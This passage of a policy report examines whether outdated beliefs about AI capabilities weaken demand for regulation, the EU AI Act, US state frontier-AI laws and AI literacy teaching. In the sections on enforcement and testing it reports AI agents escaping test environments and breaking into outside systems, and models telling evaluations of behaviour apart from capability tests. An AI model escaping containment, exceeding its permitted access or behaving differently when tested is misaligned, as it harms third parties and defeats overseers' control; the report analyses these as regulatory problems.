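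A newer trial, Bottan and Preuss's *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), had no published results as of October 2026. They planned to show each of about 1,500 people one of three videos, about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic idea, and then ask about AI regulation, among other things. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effect of learning what AI can do, because the trial's main purpose is to test whether economic literacy changes people's views.

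### When facts change policy views

Political scientists have studied for decades whether correcting people's factual mistakes changes the policies they want. In a study published in 2000, James Kuklinski and colleagues gave Illinois residents correct facts about welfare, such as its small share of the federal budget. Many had been badly wrong about these facts, often confidently, but learning the truth didn't change their views on welfare policy.

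The result was different when the researchers made the relevance of a fact obvious. They asked people what share of the budget went on welfare and what share should, then told some of them the real figure, which was much lower than most had guessed. Learning this affected their support for spending cuts. In 2001 Martin Gilens similarly found that telling Americans the crime rate had fallen reduced their support for spending more on prisons, and that telling them how little went on foreign aid reduced their wish to cut it. The effect was strongest among people who already knew a lot about politics.

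A fact seems most likely to change someone's policy view if the view depends on that fact and they notice that it does. Someone who wants to cut foreign aid because they think it takes a fifth of the budget has a reason to reconsider when they learn that it takes less than 1%. Few people have a view about AI that depends so directly on one number. A benchmark score won't change the mind of someone who wants AI companies regulated because they dislike billionaires, or of someone who opposes all new regulation on principle.

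None of the AI experiments described above linked a capability to a policy, but researchers could do so by copying Kuklinski's second method. They could ask people to guess the length of the longest software job that AI can complete without help half the time, and then ask how long that job would have to be for them to want the government to test models before release. They could then tell a random half of the respondents METR's figure of 27 hours. Suppose someone guessed one hour and said that testing should begin at eight. If outdated beliefs suppress demand for oversight, learning the figure should make that person more likely to support testing. Asking for the threshold first could make people feel obliged to be consistent, so the result would be an upper estimate of how much a news story could increase support.

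### Demand among people who know little

Many people who know little about AI already want it regulated. In the three-country survey, only 24% correctly said that language models work by prediction, even though a correct answer gave them a chance of a small payment. Guessing among the three options would have given 33%. Yet 64% of those who hadn't read a political statement wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. "Intervene" can include promoting AI, but many of the reasons people gave concerned job losses or distrust of the technology.

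The seven-country survey allows a rougher but more general check. Average support for regulation was 5.28 out of 7, and about 23% of respondents answered all three knowledge questions correctly. Even if all of them had given a 7, everyone else would have averaged about 4.8, above the neutral midpoint of 4. Average support was above the midpoint in all seven countries, from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical rules, prioritizing safety over innovation made a proposal about 12 points more likely to be chosen.

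In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute wanted results like these, but other pollsters' findings are broadly similar. Experts don't appear much more relaxed about regulation than the public. McClain and colleagues found that both groups worried that the government would regulate AI too little, though they disagreed widely about whether AI will be good for the country.

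The release of ChatGPT, which showed the public what AI can do, may have increased demand for regulation among local US officials. Hatz and colleagues found that the share of these officials who wanted AI regulated rose between spring 2022, before the release, and spring 2023, after it. The share went from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The 25-point rise among Republicans is far larger than any effect on demand for intervention in the experiments, but there was no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard of ChatGPT. The officials may have been responding to alarming news coverage, to what other politicians were saying, or to ChatGPT itself.

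General support for regulation also doesn't show whether people want the rules that frontier AI would require. In the same surveys, 72% of the officials thought it would be beneficial to regulate *deployed* AI systems to ensure they are safe, robust and fair, and 52% said the same of checking hiring systems for bias. Neither rule would necessarily cover an unreleased model that a company uses internally. The researchers wrote the list of policies, so we can't conclude that the officials had overlooked such models. But someone who doesn't know that unreleased models can be far ahead of public ones could strongly support both rules without thinking to ask for one that covers them.

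## Have outdated assumptions about AI weakened laws and scrutiny?

An outdated picture of AI could weaken oversight in four ways. Politicians might neglect AI because they think it can't do much. They might hold hearings but spend them on weaknesses that newer systems don't have. They might write rules for the kinds of system they know and leave out later kinds, including the most capable systems, even when voters want strict rules. Officials might also be unable to judge what AI can do, and so depend on the companies to tell them.

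Lobbying, party politics and slow procedure also weaken laws, so a weak law and an outdated belief about AI can coexist without one having caused the other. The belief contributed to the weakness only if lawmakers with an up-to-date understanding of AI would have acted differently.

### Attention in the 2026 midterms

AI got plenty of attention in the US congressional elections of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys reported by the Financial Times and summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Transformer was more cautious, judging that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races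 and ballot measures, though AI safety campaign groups did well and industry groups did poorly.

Judging by the quizzes, most of these voters knew little about what the most advanced AI could do, but they could object to their electricity bills without that knowledge. Outdated beliefs did not keep AI off the political agenda, at least in the US in 2026.

Outdated assumptions could affect which parts of the subject get attention. People outside a company can see the chatbot their child talks to, but not a model the company hasn't released. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills before Congress in August, has 27 entries on civil liberties and consumer protection, 17 of which concern faked, imitated or AI-generated images, voices and other content. The only bill on the tracker that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025,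 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. Even the bill by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders to halt the building of AI data centres, one of the most drastic on the list, calls for federal review of AI products "before their release", so a model used only inside a company might escape review.

We would expect this pattern if legislators' understanding of AI dated from the arrival of image generators. But legislators responding to constituents hurt by fake nude pictures would produce the same pattern, even if their understanding of AI were current.

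The evidence about hearings is also thin. The 3% pass rate for AI bill summaries is a documented case of dated evidence in a hearing, but it led to no law, and other House members had been quick to ask about Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher could use hearing transcripts to date the system behind each claim about what AI can or can't do, but nobody seems to have done this.

### How the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models

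The European Union's AI Act is the best case for testing whether outdated assumptions lead to rules for the wrong systems, because its successive drafts are public. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament then negotiated it for more than two and a half years.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) describes a proposal to address the risks "associated with certain uses" of AI. The proposal sorted those uses into four levels. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and light ones on uses such as chatbots, whose users had to be told they were talking to a machine. It put no new duties on other uses. A system's level depended on its *intended purpose*,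 meaning the use its provider described in the instructions and advertising.

This works well for a program that only sorts job applications. A language model can sort applications, write poems and help with a cyberattack, and its provider may not intend any particular one of these uses. The proposal had no category for such a model. If a recruitment firm built a screening tool on one, the duties would fall on the firm, which might know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

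General-purpose models already existed. OpenAI had published GPT-3 almost a year before the proposal, so the Commission had the chance to know about them.

Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021, made the gap explicit in the first revision by adding an article on general-purpose AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), selling or using such a system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed this. The text the Council of the EU (2022) circulated that May added a title on general-purpose AI and placed duties on its providers.

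The French draft is also the best evidence of what the negotiators had in mind. It defined general-purpose AI by the functions it performs, and gave as examples recognising images and speech, generating audio and video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. These sound like components that a software company might buy and build into a product. The list doesn't mention acting over many steps without supervision, or writing programs, although GitHub's Copilot had been suggesting code to programmers since June 2021. The narrow examples suggest that the negotiators' idea of AI was a little out of date, but they did no legal harm because the list was open-ended.

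National ambassadors unanimously agreed on the Council's version on 18 November 2022, as the Council of the EU (2022) recorded when it sent the text to ministers for approval on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. European governments had changed course on general-purpose AI at least six months before that release, so ChatGPT was not what made them notice it.

The Council's solution was still weak. It brought general-purpose systems into the law but continued to regulate them by use. The duties applied only where a system might serve a high-risk use, and the Commission was to work out the details later. A provider could also avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

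ChatGPT's release made it politically possible to regulate AI models themselves. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on them, whatever people used them for. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed instead that the makers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and all three governments feared that strict rules would hold European firms back. By then ChatGPT had been out for a year and these governments would have known what language models did, so industrial policy explains their resistance much better than ignorance does.

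The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. It included separate rules for general-purpose models and, as the presidency's note to the Council of the EU had proposed, a central AI Office to oversee them.

An outdated picture of AI probably did shape the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, and the legislative process corrected it before the law took effect. Slow learning was only part of the reason the correction took so long. About 63 months passed between the proposal and the date the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and 32 of those months came after the December 2023 deal, when lawmakers had already decided what to do about these models. During those 32 months, the best models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

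### Where the duties stand in late 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks.

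The AI Office can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce the model's risks and have the model withdrawn from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission prefers persuasion to penalties, and calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

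The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests that attracted the most notice went to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a security test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed passwords it took to be part of the exercise.

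### Harm before release

These models were still in testing, and the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said that the law "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and "never envisaged" agents escaping from it. An anonymous Commission official said the Commission won't enforce the law during testing but can act once a model has escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Scannell's and the official's comments from a Euronews report.

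The evaluation group Apollo Research has made the related argument that a company has deployed a model once it uses it internally, so the research exemption no longer applies even if the public never gets access. No court has yet tested this argument or the Commission's.

The exemption rests on the assumption that an AI system can't do much damage until someone sells it or puts it to use, which now looks outdated. A version of the exemption was already in the Slovenian text of November 2021, when few people would have worried about an experiment breaking into another company's systems. But the drafters also wanted to leave scientists alone, which was a good reason unrelated to what AI can do.

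Lawmakers also had some warning before the deal. In March 2023 OpenAI published the results of tests on whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It largely failed, but the tests showed that specialists already took the possibility seriously. After the Act became law, independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that sign the code must guard against insider threats, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. The code's drafters had therefore considered escapes by 2025, even if those who wrote the exemption had not.

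The exemption is the clearest example here of a rule that covers the wrong systems. Its documented effect so far is legal uncertainty, and nobody has shown that it let a company escape enforcement. The Commission sent its questions despite the exemption. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into AI companies, and a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under California's computer crime law, which was written long before anyone thought an AI agent could hack.

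### Counting computation

Laws with special rules for the most capable AI models usually identify those models by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in *floating-point operations*, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26.

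A common rule of thumb puts training at about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

just under the EU's line.

The threshold ignores the computation spent using the model. Writing a token takes about 2N operations, or 2 × 10^11 for this model. Suppose OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had used it, with 10,000 agents each writing 50 tokens a second for 88 hours. They would have written about 160 billion tokens, which takes roughly 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the EU threshold. The real model was surely larger, and the estimate omits the computation for reading, but a regulator who added use to the total could still easily miss the difference between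 one chatbot conversation and a run that solved a Millennium problem.

Training is also becoming more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held since the December 2023 deal, an ability that then took 10^25 operations to train now takes about one twenty-third as many (2^(36/8) ≈ 23). A model with abilities that the negotiators wanted to cover could therefore fall well below the threshold.

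The EU's rules still cover the frontier companies, because their newest models use far more computation than the threshold. About a dozen companies exceed it, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to inno3's *Open source and AI*. The threshold misses smaller models, including those that learn from a larger model's answers. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can exempt one above it.

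The EU's negotiators agreed on their threshold nine months before OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model to do much better by reasoning for longer before it answers, so they can fairly claim that the importance of computation during use wasn't yet obvious. California's legislators passed SB 53 a year after o1, so they can't make that claim, but they still chose a training threshold, combined with a test of company size. A company can estimate training computation before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. A legislator who fully understood reasoning models could therefore still reasonably choose a training threshold as a first filter. The threshold becomes a problem if officials treat everything below it as safe.

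### What companies keep to themselves

Even people who are well educated about AI and follow it closely can't know about a model that its developer has kept secret. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. So when the EU's ambassadors agreed on their text of the AI Act in November 2022, OpenAI was already using a model much better than any they could have tried.

A gap of that length would matter more now. If a company's internal models were six months ahead of its public ones and both kept to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the best internal model would have about three times the time horizon of the best public one (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2). Companies don't publish the size of this gap, and it probably varies a lot.

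The EU's effort to examine Mythos, one of the most widely discussed AI models in the world, illustrates this dependence. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the EU sought access for months before getting it in June 2026. Until August, the AI Office could request access but not compel it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests would become mandatory once the new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

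Officials' dependence on companies is well documented, but outdated beliefs didn't cause it. EU officials knew that Mythos existed and wanted to test it. In this case secrecy causes the outdated beliefs, so correcting what voters or officials believe would not remove the problem. Disclosure might remove it, and three sets of rules now require some disclosure.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
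|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Published safety plan | Required of large developers, who must then follow it | Required, in more detail than in California | Companies must write one; the full version goes to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
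| Outside testing | Developers describe how they use third parties | Similar to California | Independent evaluators for most new frontier models |

California's legislators evidently understood that companies use AI models before selling them, because SB 53 directly addresses unreleased models. Developers with revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

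The public won't see those summaries, because companies submit them confidentially, according to Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier*. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, though the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). This secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat it. But it means SB 53 can make a few officials' beliefs about AI less outdated without changing anyone else's.

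The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. Most of the incidents that Kodama and Chen list involve actual death, injury or catastrophe. The list also includes a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke deception. If a model strayed into another company's network during a security exercise without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident might not have to be reported.

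Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and its attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its concern is reasonable. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. The EU's maximum is about 15 times as high for a company of that size, but its regulators also depend on what companies tell them. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

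Outside evaluators could supply some of what confidential reports leave out. Under the EU code, they should get adequate access to a model, for a recommended minimum of 20 business days, and the documentation and computing power they need. A company may skip outside evaluation if its new model is similar to one already judged safe. Each quarter, evaluators could publish the longest time horizon they have measured on any unreleased model, without naming the company. This would reveal few trade secrets and show voters how far the frontier is from the products they can use. Evaluators could also say how long they had for testing, which kinds of access the company refused and whether it could veto their conclusions.

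METR's *Notes* shows that independent findings can correct both overestimates and underestimates of AI. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests, so anyone relying on the scores would have overrated the agents. In November it reported that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their good behaviour from tests of their ability. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell what is being tested, so even full access won't give evaluators a complete answer.

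### AI as normal technology

All this assumes that officials need to know what the best AI systems can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this knowledge matters much less than people think. They distinguish between what AI can do in principle, the products people build with it, and the slow changes organisations make to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric power, because owners first had to rebuild them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace in work where mistakes are dangerous, however quickly benchmark scores rise.

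They think harm depends mainly on where people deploy a system and what they allow it to do. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information showing whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and bank checks instead of in the model. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access institutions give it. Even a very capable system can't alter a hospital's records without access to them. They prefer *resilience*, meaning measures that limit the damage whatever AI turns out to be capable of, to policies that depend on forecasting its capabilities correctly.

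If they are right, outdated beliefs about AI do little harm to oversight. An official who thinks AI can't prove theorems can still regulate a hospital's diagnostic software well if she knows what the hospital bought, how often it is wrong and who is responsible for its mistakes. The Commission's 2021 proposal also looks wiser, because it regulated uses of AI. A rule about screening job applicants applies to any screening tool, including one built on a model that didn't exist when legislators wrote the rule.

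The harm from overestimating machines is better documented than the harm from any of the four routes. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system accuse people of fraud without human review. When the state later rechecked 22,427 of these cases, it found that about 93% involved no fraud. The system was ordinary automation, nothing like a frontier model. Officials wrongly trusted it, and knowing about the latest AI breakthroughs would not have made them more careful.

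Overstating AI's powers can also benefit AI companies, because it attracts investors and can lead to rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Soares reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. They may well be sincere, but a pause could also preserve the leading companies' advantage, so officials have a reason to check the argument independently of who makes it.

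Alarm about frontier AI may take effort away from more ordinary problems. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that "enforcement should not be headline-driven". She urged the European Commission not to devote all its resources to cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Her warning is not evidence that the Commission has neglected those rights.

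The testing incidents are the hardest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor to account for, because the models caused harm before anyone had deployed them. They could reply that the failure was still institutional, since the companies had connected a system to the internet without containing it properly. But the companies had to know what their models could do in order to contain them, and a regulator needs the same knowledge to check whether the containment is good enough. Peak capability may hardly matter for a hospital's software, but it is one of the main things a regulator needs to know about a model that is still in the laboratory and has no users.

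The European Commission can already fine makers of frontier models under rules that were added to the AI Act after its original proposal, but protections from that proposal for people screened by AI for jobs or loans do not yet apply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, while leaving its powers over general-purpose models unchanged. Some organisations will have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using high-risk systems, but according to Uuk that duty starts only on 2 December 2027.

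## Do AI literacy courses teach limits that no longer hold?

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to make sure their staff have adequate *AI literacy*, meaning the knowledge and skills that educators and officials think people need to use and judge AI. Schools and universities also teach AI literacy, and their lessons often cover what AI can't do. An outdated lesson may do more lasting harm than an old headline, because pupils hear it from someone they trust and may have to repeat it in an exam.

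### What the frameworks teach about limits

Course designers often start from a framework, a published list of what learners should know. The best-known one in American schools is the Five Big Ideas, which a group called AI4K12 introduced around 2019. Government Technology's *Advisory Group Promotes 5 Big Ideas in AI for K-12 Schools* lists them, and most still hold, such as "Computers can learn from data." The exception is the fourth, natural interaction. AI4K12 told pupils on its classroom poster that AI systems could use language only to a limited extent and lacked the reasoning and conversational abilities of even a child. This was a fair description in 2019, but it will puzzle a pupil who talks to a chatbot every day.

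*AI Learning Priorities*, from the US Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), concludes that AI4K12's guidelines need updating because of generative AI, especially on natural interaction. But revision has been slow. In March 2026, Bhuwalka was still asking AI4K12's mailing list how to fit generative AI into the Five Big Ideas, in *Are we keeping pace?* The detailed guidelines in AI4K12's *Grade Band Progression Charts* are still a draft, open for comment.

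Much research on AI literacy builds on a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, which set out 17 competencies. One of them is identifying which problems AI handles well and which are harder for it. The paper doesn't specify those problems, so the competency can't go out of date, but the lists that course and test writers have to supply can. UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published separate frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. They concentrate on human agency, ethics and accountability, so much of their content is about how people ought to use AI, and new models can't make that outdated.

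The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote the newest AI literacy framework for schools. They published a draft in May 2025, received comments from more than 2,000 people and released the final version 13 months later, on 18 June 2026. At the average pace since March 2025, the length of the tasks AI can complete would have grown about eightfold in that time.

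OECD and European Commission's draft *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) states that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, context, and originality". The German edition of the final version, OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), adds critical thinking to this list and notes that AI simulates all these things in its output. The list therefore got longer during a year of rapid AI progress. This may be because respondents to the consultation thought the draft was too positive about AI and wanted more healthy scepticism.

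The remark about simulation makes the claim almost impossible to refute. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three months after the framework came out, but anyone could call this simulated originality. The claim therefore gives pupils no idea what to expect, and many will probably take it to mean that AI can't come up with anything new. Elsewhere the OECD treats these abilities as a matter of degree. Its AI Capability Indicators, developed over five years, include one scale for creativity and another for metacognition and critical thinking, each with five levels leading towards full human equivalence.

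The framework also describes AI as working without awareness, understanding or intention. That description is open to philosophical debate, but a pupil could easily conclude from it that AI only does what people tell it to, as 41.5% of US adults already believe. However, the Gemini model in Google's security test broke into real companies' systems without being told to.

Most of the OECD and European Union's AI literacy framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), makes no claims about AI's limits. Nearly all of the 19 competences in the final English text are skills, such as deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what AI produces. The framework was meant to teach knowledge and skills that would stay relevant as AI changed, and it mostly does. One exception is a beginners' activity on matching tools to tasks, which gives AI for summarising and search engines for research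 as examples, although many chatbots now search the web.

The framework also feeds into PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will cover media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. If pupils take the test three years after the framework came out, the length of task AI can complete would have grown about 35-fold at METR's slowest published pace (doubling every seven months) and about 1,000-fold at its latest pace (doubling every 3.6 months). Neither figure is a forecast, but a question written in 2026 about something AI can't do could be out of date by the time pupils answer it.

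The first draft of the test's design avoids much of this risk. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample task in which pupils get instructions through a simulated chat, open a news page and search for other sources to judge it. The right answer depends on the news story and the sources, so a new AI model won't change it.

### Ten claims from courses and teaching materials

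Courses need examples, so they are more likely than frameworks to contain claims that go out of date. Two of the most popular courses for non-specialists are older than ChatGPT. In 2018, the University of Helsinki opened Elements of AI, a free online course made with the company now called MinnaLearn. In *Artificial intelligence needs people*, a university article promoting the course and previewing its content, the computer scientist Teemu Roos argued that AI applications were "not smart yet". The AI researcher Andrew Ng released *AI for Everyone* in 2019. He had offered a famous rule of thumb in a 2016 article for Harvard Business Review, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*.

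Other claims come from a MinnaLearn course page, *General and narrow AI*; a lesson by the software company Intric, *How Does AI Work?*, which was online in June 2026; and a guide from HAMK, a Finnish university of applied sciences. Two more come from articles about the Commission and OECD framework, one by the World Economic Forum (2025) and one by Rowe (2026) in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*.

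| Claim | Source and date | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second | Ng, 2016 | Mostly true, but no longer a useful limit |
| AI can't write an empathetic reply to a customer's email | Ng's course, 2019 | False |
| AI lacks the conversational ability of a child | AI4K12's poster, about 2019 | False |
| AI methods "can only handle fairly narrow duties" | University of Helsinki, about 2018 | False |
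| Strong AI exists "only in the entertainment industry" | MinnaLearn, undated, since revised | Depends on the definition |
| AI is "completely helpless outside its domain" | Intric, online in June 2026 | False of general models |
| AI struggles to tell fake content from authentic content | HAMK, undated | Too vague to judge |
| AI can't replicate human collaboration | World Economic Forum, May 2025 | False if it means dividing up work |
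| AI has no originality | OECD and European Union, June 2026 | Depends on the meaning |
| AI can't replace human judgement, care or relationships | Rowe, June 2026 | Mainly a value judgement |

These examples show several ways a claim about AI's limits can go wrong. They are not a random sample of teaching materials, so they can't establish how common outdated claims are.

Ng's rule was about what AI could do "now or in the near future", and his title also tied it to that time. He didn't claim that longer tasks were out of reach, and his rule doesn't imply it. But the rule is easy to remember as a limit on what AI can do, and in 2016 that limit was fairly accurate. METR's 27-hour time horizon is about 97,000 seconds, so for software tasks a one-second limit is now too low by a factor of nearly 100,000.

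Roos's claim about narrow duties was mainstream in 2018. Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* (2018) quoted Carnegie Mellon's computer science dean as saying researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking". Roos's examples were separate programs for predicting markets, recognising faces and finding documents. A single chatbot now translates, writes programs, answers science questions and describes pictures.

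Intric was still teaching the 2018 view in 2026. Its examples are mostly right, since a program that only recognises faces can't drive a car, but it wrongly concludes that every AI system is this limited. Another example is that an AI that generates text can't analyse X-rays "without specific training". That qualification makes the claim very hard to test, because there may be thousands of medical images among the billions of pictures in a general model's training data. Learners will probably remember the claim without the qualification.

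MinnaLearn has updated its page but left the old text in place. Readers first see the claim that strong AI exists only in entertainment and that this is unlikely to change for a long time. The next paragraph describes the same claim as what people thought before generative AI. The page's definition of strong AI adds to the confusion because it requires a system to be self-aware as well as able to solve a wide range of problems. AI has made enormous progress on problem-solving, but no benchmark can settle whether a system is self-aware.

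Whether AI can collaborate depends on what the World Economic Forum meant by the word. About 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof, but that doesn't make them good colleagues in the human sense. Rowe's claim about judgement, care and relationships is more durable because it is mostly about what AI *should* replace. It is already doubtful as a description of what AI does replace. In a survey the framework cites, 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, and some had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation.

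### Which claims will last

A teacher can sort such claims by asking whether next year's model could make them false. "AI can give wrong answers" will very probably stay true. So will "people remain responsible for decisions they make with AI", because it is a rule for people. The truth of "AI can't hold a conversation" always depended on the model.

Courses can't teach only durable claims, though. "AI can give wrong answers" is true of both a model that is right half the time and one that is right 97% of the time, but people should use the two very differently. To decide when to rely on AI, a learner needs to know roughly how often a particular system fails at a particular task. A good course has to teach some of this information, while making clear that it goes out of date quickly.

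### How an expired answer key works

Outdated claims do more harm in a test, because people who know better lose marks. *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals* describes a test of mostly true-or-false questions. That test is based on Long and Magerko's competencies, as is the 2023 test by Hornberger and colleagues, which has 31 multiple-choice questions and one ordering question. A third test, SAIL4ALL (2025), has a section on what AI can do.

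Suppose a test has 30 true-or-false questions, and the official answers to three of them are out of date. A student who knows all the current facts scores 27, while one who has memorised a five-year-old course scores 30. An old answer key to the Future of Life Institute's quiz would have the same effect.

Test makers have a standard check that can catch this. For each question, they compare how often the highest-scoring third of people and the lowest-scoring third give the official answer. If 80% of the top group and 50% of the bottom group do, the question has a *discrimination index* of

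D = 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30.

If the best-informed people later change their minds, the figures might become 30% and 55%, and D would fall to −0.25. A negative D means that people who do well on the rest of the test tend to get this question "wrong", so the answer key needs checking.

But the check fails if everyone learned from the same outdated course. The top scorers are then the people who remember the course best, including its mistakes, so the index stays positive even when the answer marked correct is wrong.

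An outdated answer key can also make a bad lesson look effective. Suppose a course raises students' average score by 2.5 points on the 27 questions whose keyed answers are still correct. On the other three, it raises the share of students giving the outdated answer from 40% to 90%, which adds another 1.5 points (3 × 0.5). The measured gain is four points. With a corrected key, the outdated answers would subtract 1.5 points instead, and the gain would be one point.

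### Do courses change what people believe?

The best evidence would come from randomly assigning people to a course and then checking what they think AI can do. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru at the University of Tartu came close in an experiment published in 2025, although they used a short text instead of a course. They randomly assigned some high-school students to read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, and the rest to a control group. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

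Students accepted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time. Reading about ChatGPT's limits did not significantly reduce this rate, but it did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations. In this experiment, teaching limits made students more doubtful but no better at telling when to doubt. A longer course with practice might work better, since these students read only one text.

Other evidence makes it less likely that AI literacy generally leads people to underrate AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel compared data across countries and ran six further studies. They found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, even though they tended to think it less capable. But these people were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did something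 that seems to require human qualities. The link between knowing less about AI and being willing to use it weakened for tasks that don't seem to require those qualities.

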